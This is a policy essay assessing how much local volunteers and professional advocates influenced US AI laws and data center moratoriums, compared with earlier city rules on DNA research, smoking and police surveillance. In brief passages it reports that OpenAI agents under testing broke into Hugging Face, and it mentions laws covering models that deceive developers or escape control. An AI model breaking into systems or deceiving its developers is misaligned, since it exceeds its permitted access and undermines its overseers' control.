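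Even if all ten bills passed, they would not address much of what worried Coxon. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a rule about products on sale in New York would probably not have applied. Coxon told the Council that a shutdown switch "may be helpful in the short term" but that the country needed to slow down frontier development, which the Council can't order. Menin hopes her bills will prompt the federal government and other places to act, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

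Coxon's resignation probably did more than any volunteer group to bring about the hearing. Menin had been sponsoring AI bills since 2024 and didn't need persuading, so a local group could have helped her most by finding witnesses or securing votes.

### Seattle's moratorium

On April 10, 2026, news broke that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city's electric utility, about building five large data centers. Together the data centers would have used a third as much electricity as the whole city was using. Over the next two months or so, more than 98,000 people sent letters asking the City Council and Mayor Katie Wilson for a pause, Common Dreams reports. That is about one sender for every eight residents, if all the senders lived in Seattle. Two of the companies dropped their plans while the letters were still arriving.

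More than 50 organisations also signed a letter of support, including the teachers' union, the hotel workers' union and environmental groups. At the council meeting in June, about 50 people spoke in favour of the moratorium, citing water, the climate, the cost of living, jobs, government surveillance and a general distrust of technology companies. The council then voted 9 to 0 to pause permits for new large data centers for a year, and passed a resolution to study their effects. Seattle was then the largest American city to have done this.

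The campaign's organisers belonged to Washington AI Resistance, a network that formed before the five data centers became public knowledge. It grew out of public forums on AI held the previous autumn and winter by Seattle's branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, the climate group 350 Seattle and an activist group called Troublemakers. The network spent the 2026 legislative session supporting state bills on AI and data centers, most of which failed. Councilmember Debora Juarez counted nine such bills that her office had followed, and only one passed. But the network kept its mailing lists and partnerships, and Lauren Redfield, one of the organisers, says these let it act quickly when news of the data centers came out.

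Her explanation is plausible, but nobody can tell how many of the letters would have come without the network, since a proposal to use a third of a city's electricity was always going to be unpopular. The council told Ben Jones of 350 Seattle that it had received more comments about data centers than about all other issues combined. With so many comments, the nine councilmembers could hardly have doubted what residents thought, and it probably didn't matter that many of the letters were likely near copies. Max Blair's congressman, by contrast, had apparently heard almost nothing from voters about AI.

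Washington AI Resistance isn't an AI safety group in the way PauseAI is. Its members mainly object to AI's effects on jobs and the climate and to the power of billionaires, and the moratorium doesn't limit the models that companies in Seattle may train. After the vote, the network published a People's AI Bill of Rights, whose proposals include a ban on facial recognition in consumer goods and a fee to make up for taxes lost to automation. The organisers want to use the year's pause to press for city rules, then take the councilmembers' support to the state legislature, where they lost in the spring. Two nearby cities, Burien and Renton, were considering their own moratoriums.

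### Data center campaigns across the country

By one count, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centers in the spring of 2026, more than double the number in January. Local opposition held up more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These totals don't show how many projects residents have stopped, because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones and a few giant proposals can account for most of the money. Still, the opposition to data centers is much bigger than the AI safety movement, whose largest American march drew a few hundred people.

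In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. The planning commission's vice chair told them that three people normally attended. They came to oppose a zoning exemption for a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning, according to Understanding AI.

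A proposed data center gives residents something local to oppose and a date on which officials will decide. The planning commission has the right to refuse it. Residents know where it would be built and can ask how it would affect their electricity bills. They also don't have to agree about AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still object to a substation at the end of the road. One of the Howell organisers described opponents ranging from young people with nose rings to grandmothers with walkers.

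Some of residents' claims about data centers are wrong, or at least exaggerated. Nearly two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, and an analysis by the news site Heatmap found that press reports cited water more often than any other reason for local opposition. Understanding AI argues that data centers use little water compared with factories, farming or leisure, and that some AI safety advocates are right to consider the issue overblown.

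Whatever AI's share of national water use, one large data center that evaporates water for cooling can strain a small water system in a dry summer. Residents can reasonably ask for the figures before they vote or testify. Developers have sometimes kept such details confidential, and the People's AI Bill of Rights would ban some nondisclosure agreements for data centers. The local risk is a good reason to ask about water at a particular site, but it doesn't support the broader claim that AI is using up the country's water.

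Electricity is a safer subject, because data centers use a great deal of it and utilities sometimes pass the cost of new equipment on to all their customers. Microsoft and other companies have pledged to prevent this, and a city council could write that pledge into a permit.

### Does stopping a building slow AI down?

Developers need enormous numbers of computers to train frontier models, so in principle anything that makes data centers scarcer or more expensive slows them down. One city's moratorium probably slows them very little, because a company can apply in the next county and lose only the time it takes to move. If the next site already has land and power, it may lose a few months of one building's output.

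Training is also the easiest kind of computing to move. Chatbot users notice a delay if the data center is far away, but a training run can take place in a remote desert without affecting them. A city is therefore more likely to turn away data centers that serve nearby customers than the ones that train the most dangerous models. A moratorium on all large data centers applies to every kind, including those that store hospital records. It isn't clear that anyone would have trained a frontier model in the five Seattle buildings.

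The effect could be larger if many places refused data centers at once, because few sites have enough electricity and a developer who had lost several would have to settle for slower or more expensive ones. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has placed a statewide moratorium on building data centers. Leaving a state is harder for developers than leaving a city, but they can still build in other states. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide ban on construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. That would stop companies from making towns compete with one another, but it would also push some companies to build abroad, where American campaigners can't vote.

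For a group mainly worried about human extinction, meeting potential allies may be the better reason to join a data center campaign. Hundreds of residents who have learned how to fill a council meeting could help when a state bill on AI training comes up, but they may stop campaigning once the data center is blocked. Seattle's organisers are trying to keep residents involved by giving them something else to ask for while the permits are on hold.

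## How much did advocacy groups contribute to the AI laws passed so far?

Professional advocates helped write California's law on frontier AI developers, which would probably not exist without them. There is much less record of what local volunteers contributed. Their strongest claim to influence is the US Senate's July 2025 rejection of a ban on state AI laws. Volunteers had phoned senators to oppose the ban, but so had many others with more influence, and nobody can say how much difference the volunteers made.

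### A test of influence

Groups that campaign for a law usually claim some credit when it passes. One can judge this claim by asking who drafted the bill, who testified or wrote letters for it, and whether any votes or wording changed afterward. One also has to guess what would have happened if the group had not campaigned. A letter of support proves little, because the legislator may have planned to vote for the bill anyway. Changes in wording are better evidence, since somebody must have asked for them, but in these cases the requests usually came from the bill's opponents.

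It also matters whether volunteers or professionals did the work. A nonprofit's paid lawyers and lobbyists are professional advocates, even if they want the same things as PauseAI's volunteers. Professional advocates are fairly easy to identify in California because the state publishes the names of each bill's sponsors. A sponsor there is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and usually helps write it and find votes for it. The legislator who introduces the bill is called the author.

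| Measure | What happened | Professional advocates | Local volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Sponsored it and got it to the governor | Hard to separate from Encode's staff |
| California, SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Sponsored it; it probably depended on them | Some groups endorsed it; no visible effect |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; in force from January 1, 2027 | Worked on the bill, then lost its strongest parts | No visible effect |
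| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed on July 6, 2026 | Cannot be told apart | Cannot be told apart |
| Ban on state AI laws | Senate removed it, 99 to 1, in July 2025 | Part of a very broad opposition | Phoned senators; cannot be told apart |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Promoted them alongside AI companies | No visible part |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both houses of Congress | Divided | Petitions, after its sponsors had announced it |

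### SB 1047, the bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt a safety plan before training one, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and hire outside auditors, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill would not have required developers to get a licence or banned any model just for being large, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But it could have stopped a company from releasing a product, which none of California's later disclosure rules can do.

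The bill's sponsors were Encode (then called Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Economic Security California Action works on economic policy, and its director, Teri Olle, argued for the bill without relying on extinction risk. In a statement released by Sen. Scott Wiener's office, she said it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power".

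The technology industry lobbied hard against California's AI safety bill, as Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then supported the bill. *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) lists the company among the supporters, along with Elon Musk and the newspaper's own editorial board. In August, after advice from industry, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, according to Maria Bustamante. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

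Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it chose which models to regulate by how much money and computing power went into training them, and gave too little weight to how people would use them. By then, advocates had only the governor left to persuade, and he had 39 million constituents. The experiments on smoking and bullying bills measured legislators' votes, so they give little idea of how a few hundred calls might have affected his decision.

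The sponsors had still achieved something. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom conceded that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about the dangers of AI. That may have been mere politeness, but he also appointed a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier models, and he probably wouldn't have done so that month if he hadn't just vetoed a bill on the subject. The sponsors' statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), says the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement.

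### SB 53, the bill that passed

The experts recommended transparency in their June 2025 report. Wiener amended a second bill, SB 53, to follow their advice, and Newsom signed it that September. Most of the law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. California set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as did the 2026 House draft. Developers must also publish their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

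Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection. A company that breaks its own plan or fails to publish required information can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

Under California's law, each company writes its own safety plan and must follow it, but the state doesn't decide how safe a model has to be. According to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, the bill turned promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into legal duties. In a letter of support, the sponsors similarly called its demands on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They meant to reassure legislators, but the comparison also fairly describes how much the law added. A company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead,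 but in California it would now have to publish and explain the change.

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, with the Secure AI Project, a policy nonprofit, as the third sponsor. It was far weaker than SB 1047 from the start, and it lost more on the way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", among them these:

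| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summary to the state |
| Local rules on the same subject | Allowed | Barred |

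The changes to the definition of an incident could matter more than any of these. A developer that loses control of a model has had a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt. As far as anyone has reported, nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would not have counted under that heading. (It might have counted under another, which covers models that deceive their developers outside a test.)

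Business won most of these arguments, judging by who changed the text. Encode said the governor's office also helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Some of the business groups still opposed the amended bill.

The groups that sponsored SB 1047 probably influenced the laws that followed. Without that bill, the governor's advisers would probably not have written the June 2025 expert report that Wiener built his later bill on. Another legislator might eventually have written something similar, but California would then have acted later, and New York would have had no California law to copy.

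### Where were the volunteers?

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists 48 supporters of SB 53, counting the sponsors, and eight opponents, all from business. Most of the supporters are research organisations, unions, companies and professional advocacy groups. At least two rely mainly on volunteers: Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group that campaigns against surveillance, and Indivisible California StateStrong, which organises local progressive groups. PauseAI isn't on the list. Its members may have phoned their legislators without the organisation writing a letter, but the analysis doesn't mention any such calls.

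Volunteers would also have had few votes to win. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, and every Senate committee that voted on it was unanimous. The Assembly vote in September was 45 to 7. Even calls as effective as those in Michigan would not have changed the result. The wording and the governor's signature mattered more, and both were settled in private talks that volunteers weren't invited to.

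Encode is the difficult case because it is a student organisation that also employs professionals, and outsiders can't tell how much of its influence came from its members and how much from its lawyers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer, worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, then moved to Encode, where he worked on SB 53 and on New York's bill. Someone who has negotiated three bills in two years knows which clauses a governor's staff will object to, and a student chapter couldn't easily replace that knowledge. The students may also have helped by giving legislators young constituents to meet and by making it harder to dismiss a bill as the project of a few researchers.

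### New York and Illinois

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes championed New York's RAISE Act in the legislature. Bores had studied computer science and worked in the technology industry, so he had little need for volunteers to explain AI to him. The version they got through both houses in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

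Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and in December she proposed replacing most of the bill's text with language based on California's law. Two advocacy organisations, ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, arranged a letter from more than 150 parents asking her not to change the bill. Hochul signed it that month, but only after the legislature had agreed to changes that removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

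The final version of the act requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed this version.

The parents were the most visible constituents in any of these cases, but they did not get what their letter asked for. The letter may have made it harder for Hochul to veto the bill outright, but she seems to have wanted to sign something. The final text plainly shows the influence of both the industry and California's SB 53. The latter was an unfortunate result for SB 53's sponsors. They had accepted a weaker law in California because it was the one they could get, and that law gave Hochul a ready-made alternative to the stronger bill New York's legislators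 had already passed. The super PAC Leading the Future later spent heavily to keep Bores out of Congress.

Illinois became the third state with a safety law for frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Legislators in a third state can borrow wording and arguments from the first two, so they may need much less help from advocates, whether professional or volunteer. This makes Illinois a poor place to look for proof that either kind mattered. Crediting local volunteers would require specific evidence, such as a legislator who changed sides after hearing from constituents, or a clause that a local group requested and that neither earlier law contains.

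### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause would probably have prevented SB 53 and the RAISE Act from taking effect. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote preserved states' power to enforce their own AI laws, which mattered more to supporters of those laws than any single bill.

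A few days before the vote, the clause still had a real chance of surviving, despite the lopsided final margin. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a compromise with the clause's main backer, Ted Cruz of Texas, that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws. She then abandoned the deal, saying it would not protect children and artists, and the clause no longer had the votes. Almost everyone, including Cruz, then voted to remove it. The campaign needed to win over a few Republicans, and the other votes followed.

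State officials had their own reason to fight the ban: it would have taken away their powers. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* presents a letter signed by 260 state legislators. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also sent letters. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the National Conference of State Legislatures calling the ban "a clear overreach". Blackburn's state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Around the same time, the Alliance for Secure AI, a new nonprofit in Washington, launched a six-figure advertising campaign about the risks of AI.

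Volunteers also used less expensive methods. PauseAI and Encode ran phone banks. People worried about AI shared scripts asking senators to invoke a rule against putting non-budget matters in a budget bill. Opponents of the clause could send the Senate a ready-made message through the ACLU's *Congress* campaign page. *Stop Congress from deregulating AI*, a later petition against a second attempt, says that "Americans spoke up" and the Senate listened. That claim is little evidence of public influence, because petitions are written to persuade people that signing works.

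This seems to have been mainly a high-level policy push. If PauseAI's volunteers had made no calls, the governors, attorneys general and child safety groups would still have been involved, and Blackburn would still have had the same Tennessee law to defend. The five-year compromise might well have gone through without the state officials. Congressional staff also tend to discount form messages like those the ACLU offered.

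Letters from governors and calls from volunteers may have worked together. A Republican senator who crosses his party's leaders wants to know that people at home will approve, and a governor's letter is more convincing if constituents are calling too. Calls from Tennessee in the last weekend of June could have mattered even if calls from California didn't. Blackburn's office could largely settle the question by releasing its tally of calls for that week. Without that tally or similar evidence, it is unclear whether the volunteers deserve almost no credit or quite a lot.

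Volunteers may still be better suited to defending state laws than to writing them. A vote was coming, as in the experiments that changed votes, and callers could object to Congress overruling the state without caring about extinction.

### Laws that the companies wanted

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two more AI laws, this time with the backing of OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for organisations that the state can approve to check AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with state law. They must be independent of the companies they examine. Bauer-Kahan said that industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

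However, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that audits remain voluntary, but that a company that has one may find it easier to defend itself if someone sues over harm from its AI. A year earlier, legislators had removed mandatory audits from SB 53 to satisfy business. The new rules for auditors could become important if a later law requires audits, because that law will need qualified people to carry them out.

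A frontier developer would have reason to support this, since it costs little, offers some legal protection and answers the complaint that nobody outside the company checks its models. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its support in a post that also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it didn't want California to set its own standards while national and international ones were still being written.

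Professionals ran the campaign for SB 813 from the beginning. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, had championed it since 2025. Local volunteers don't appear to have played any part, and they had less reason to, since the law doesn't require developers to do anything.

Nine days after signing, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. In it, he also asked experts how to strengthen the state's safety laws, and raised the possibility of auditors inside frontier companies and a kill switch that the government could verify. In the days between the two signings, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and there was a week of alarming news. No group is known to have lobbied for the order, and the news would be enough to explain it. Still, the order suggests that a governor who had spent two years narrowing AI bills could change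 his position within days when public concern rose.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026 is the first of these measures to include the pause that PauseAI and similar groups have been asking for since 2023. The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers could not train or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or release one they had already built, according to The Standard. The planned federal department would raise or lower the threshold each year.

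The permanent ban would cover AI that only matches humans, as well as AI that surpasses them. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. The bill would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would ban systems with certain warning signs too, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies that broke the law could be dissolved.

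The sponsors' stated reasons have little to do with constituent lobbying. When they announced the bill on September 3, they cited the attack on Hugging Face and quoted the agents' messages to one another (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They also reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of their promises to stop if the technology became too dangerous. Casar had been persuaded by a book by longtime advocates of a ban, so the movement can take some credit for the idea, but that credit belongs more to writers and researchers than to local groups.

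Some employees of AI companies have since endorsed the bill, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Food & Water Watch, an environmental organisation, has a petition, *Congress*, that asks members to pass the bill, so the campaigns against data centers and against superintelligence have at least begun to share supporters.

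Ordinary people have also started petitions, with modest results. On September 10, after reading about the warnings from Anthropic researchers, a user called Courtney started a petition on Resistbot, a service that sends messages to elected officials. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* received 645 signatures. Another Resistbot petition, *No More Blank Checks for AI*, asks members of Congress to co-sponsor this bill and a moratorium on data centers, and had 86 signatures. In Seattle, more than 98,000 people had written to the city about five buildings.

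The professional groups disagree about the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously, but its head, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Steinhauser has managed campaigns for Republican members of Congress and may well think that a bill from two leading progressives would put Republicans off. ControlAI wants superintelligence banned worldwide but refuses to support data center moratoriums because they don't address extinction risk, so it could not sign the second petition as written. It now runs its own local Citizens Chapters, so it could send constituents to members of Congress as well as brief them. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that opposes the bill, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices.

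Neither version of the bill had left committee by December 2026, and both will expire when this Congress ends on January 3. Democrats, who will then take over both houses, could revive it, and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original co-sponsor, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. But many of the House members interested in AI safety are more cautious. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership in it.

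Members will have to add their names to a new bill in January, which gives local groups a clear chance to show that their visits have some influence, if they leave some similar offices unvisited for comparison.

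## What happened when cities regulated a technology first?

American cities have sometimes regulated a new technology before most states or Congress did. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed safety rules for genetic engineering in 1977 and still enforces a version of them. City smoking restrictions spread in the same decade and helped bring about statewide laws in some places. City restrictions on police surveillance have been less durable, and New Orleans dropped its ban on facial recognition in under two years. In each case the city regulated something inside its own borders, which is much harder to do with AI.

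| | Recombinant DNA | Indoor smoking | Police surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Harvard biologists and a local newspaper | Nonsmokers' groups | Civil liberties groups and residents |
| What the city controlled | Laboratories within its limits | Restaurants, workplaces and shops | Its own police and contracts |
| Who else acted | Eight other cities and two states | More than 1,600 local governments and most states | At least 25 localities by 2021 |
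| Main opponents | Scientists who wanted to start work | Tobacco companies | Police and equipment makers |
| What lasted | The rules and the committee that enforces them | Many of the laws, though some states barred stricter local ones | Some laws; others weakened or reversed |

### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge for work with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Some Harvard biologists objected, and a local weekly exposed the dispute. Nobody was sure whether an altered microbe could escape and make people ill. According to Cambridge Day, there were Nobel laureates on both sides.

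The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, hated Harvard and warned that a "Frankenstein" might come out of the laboratory. He also made the scientists explain themselves to laypeople. In a recording transcribed in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told them to "refrain from using the alphabet" because he and most people in the room didn't understand their abbreviations.

After the second of two packed hearings, the council voted 5 to 4 for a moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. It was to last three months according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, or six according to Cambridge Day. The council called it a "good faith" moratorium, which suggests it was relying on the universities to comply, and they did. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, admires the scientists for stopping but thinks many people took it as an admission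 that the work was dangerous.

The council also asked for a citizens' board to study the question. Some people wanted advocates from both sides on it, but the city manager rejected this in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). He appointed residents with no experience of biological research, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. The board met twice a week for four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The members agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research. Vellucci still wanted a ban, but after losing he voted for the ordinance, which passed 9 to 0 in February 1977.

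The NIH's guidelines covered the researchers it funded, but Cambridge applied the same standards to privately funded work (GBH, *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026). A new biohazards committee would review every proposed experiment and visit the laboratories. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also required institutions to test their altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and to try to find out whether any survived in laboratory workers' intestines. The fine for breaking the rules was only $200 a day, but the city's health commissioner could also close the laboratory. The council banned the most hazardous class of experiments.

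The ordinance followed any changes the NIH made to its guidelines, so the council didn't have to rewrite it as the science changed. But if the NIH decided an experiment was less dangerous than it had thought in 1976, the city's committee still had to approve it. This was a sensible way for nine councillors to regulate a subject they didn't understand. They did less well on their own in 1981, when they required laboratories to be "totally and completely free" of rodents and insects. The former chairman of the citizens' board told them this was impossible, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

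By then companies wanted to use the technique commercially. The council had revived the citizens' board in 1980 to consider manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The rules for companies ended up stricter than the original ones for universities, but the companies still came. Vellucci attended the opening of the Swiss firm Biogen's laboratory in the early 1980s and said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", according to *From Controversy to Cure*. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city.

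Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee today, believes clear rules helped attract Biogen. That may be true, but Biogen co-founder Phillip Sharp was a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and any biotechnology company had good reason to be near MIT and Harvard. The industry's growth is strong evidence that strict local rules didn't drive it away, but much weaker evidence that they attracted it.

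The public health disaster that people feared never happened in Cambridge or anywhere else. In the late 1970s, Congress debated bills to regulate the research nationally, including some that would have overridden local rules, but passed none of them.

### Smoking laws, from cities to states

Volunteers began much of the campaign against indoor smoking. In 1971 residents of Maryland founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution, or GASP, and nonsmokers elsewhere set up branches. Activists in California put statewide restrictions on the ballot in 1978 and 1980 but lost both times to well-funded tobacco industry campaigns. They then turned to city councils, which could usually restrict smoking in restaurants and workplaces under their ordinary powers to protect health.

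Tobacco companies were weaker in local politics. They could keep lobbyists in every state capital but hardly in every town, and councilmembers had to face the nonsmokers who lived nearby. More than 1,600 local governments eventually passed laws on indoor smoking. The industry's best defence was preemption, in which state law overrides local law. It had more influence in state legislatures, where a single vote could undo much of what a campaign had won in dozens of cities.

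*Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) examined whether local smoking laws made a state law more likely. The study followed all 50 states and every city with more than 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000. It looked at restrictions on smoking in government buildings, restrictions on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs, a practice that had made it easier for children to get them.

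Local laws could make a statewide law more or less likely. Each local law shows state legislators that the idea is popular and workable. Restaurant owners who fear losing smokers to the next town may even ask for a statewide rule. Shipan and Volden call this the snowball effect. But there could also be a pressure valve effect, because the people who most want a law tend to live in the places that pass one first, and they may stop campaigning once they have it.

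Across all states together, local laws made no clear difference. The effect depended on how professional the legislature was, meaning how well it paid its members, how many staff they had and how long they met. These are the study's estimates for restaurant laws, with pay in 2000 dollars:

| Legislators' yearly pay | Chance of a state law in a given year, with no local laws | The same, with half the population under local laws |
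|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Well-paid legislators with staff have time to notice what cities are doing and adopt the idea themselves, which is the snowball effect. Legislators who meet for a few weeks a year are glad to leave the issue to the cities, which is the pressure valve effect. On the study's broader measure of professionalism, the pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half the states, and the snowball effect was clearly stronger in only a small minority.

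Strong allies in the state capital could also make local laws more useful. In states where health organisations were among the ten most influential lobbies, extending local rules on cigarette sales to another 10% of residents raised the odds of a state law by about 16%. Where they weren't among the top 20, the same change cut the odds by 56%. The results for restaurants and government buildings followed the same pattern but could have been due to chance.

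The study accounted for each state's ideology, tobacco production and share of smokers, but it couldn't assign local laws at random. The large snowball effect also depends on a few states with well-paid legislatures, such as California, which may have differed in ways the study didn't measure. The study left out preemption because there were too few cases to explain why states used it. Other states were the most reliable influence on whether a state passed a law. For a state with four neighbours, each neighbour that had passed a law raised the state's odds of passing one by 59% in any given year.

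Cities copied each other for several reasons. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) studied the 675 largest American cities and found that they learned from earlier laws, imitated bigger cities and worried about losing business to their neighbours. State governments also forced some cities to act or to hold back.

### Police surveillance

In 2016 officials in 11 cities began proposing laws to control the surveillance equipment that local police could buy. Seventeen national organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had helped develop the effort, according to the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*. Under a typical law, a police department that wants a new tool must publish a report on its likely effects and a policy for using it. The council then votes on whether to allow it.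 Many of the laws also require annual reports, and a few let residents sue, according to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a survey by criminal defence lawyers. Each council was making rules for its own police, so it didn't have to claim power over the companies that made the equipment. By January 2021 at least 25 localities had passed some form of limits or oversight, according to S.T.O.P.'s *New CCOPS on the Beat*.

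San Francisco went further in May 2019 and became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The law grew out of a 2009 error by a different technology, an automatic licence-plate reader that mistook Denise Green's car for a stolen one. Six police officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city spent $500,000 settling her lawsuits, according to Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). The ban left companies, private individuals and the federal government free to use facial recognition. ABA Journal's *San Francisco supervisors vote to ban facial recognition technology by city agencies* reported that the city's police weren't using it. That must have made the ban easier to pass, since detectives weren't losing a tool that had solved cases.

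Other cities and a few states followed, many of them in 2020 after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd. Some soon changed their minds. *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* (Metz) describes how New Orleans banned the technology with no votes against and then, in July 2022, voted 4 to 2 to let police use it for violent crimes. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) reports that homicides there had risen 67% over two years and that developers were lobbying harder. A police sergeant told the council that police had a picture of a suspected serial rapist during the ban but identified him only after another abduction and rape, according to *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (Security Industry Association, 2022). The source is an industry trade association, but a councilmember would find the sergeant's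 account hard to answer.

The New Orleans police had hidden their use of facial recognition from the council for years before the ban, according to EPIC (2022). Even after the city reversed the ban, officers needed a superior's permission to use the technology, and the council soon required quarterly reports. Virginia also banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then in 2022 allowed it only with software at least 98% accurate across demographic groups.

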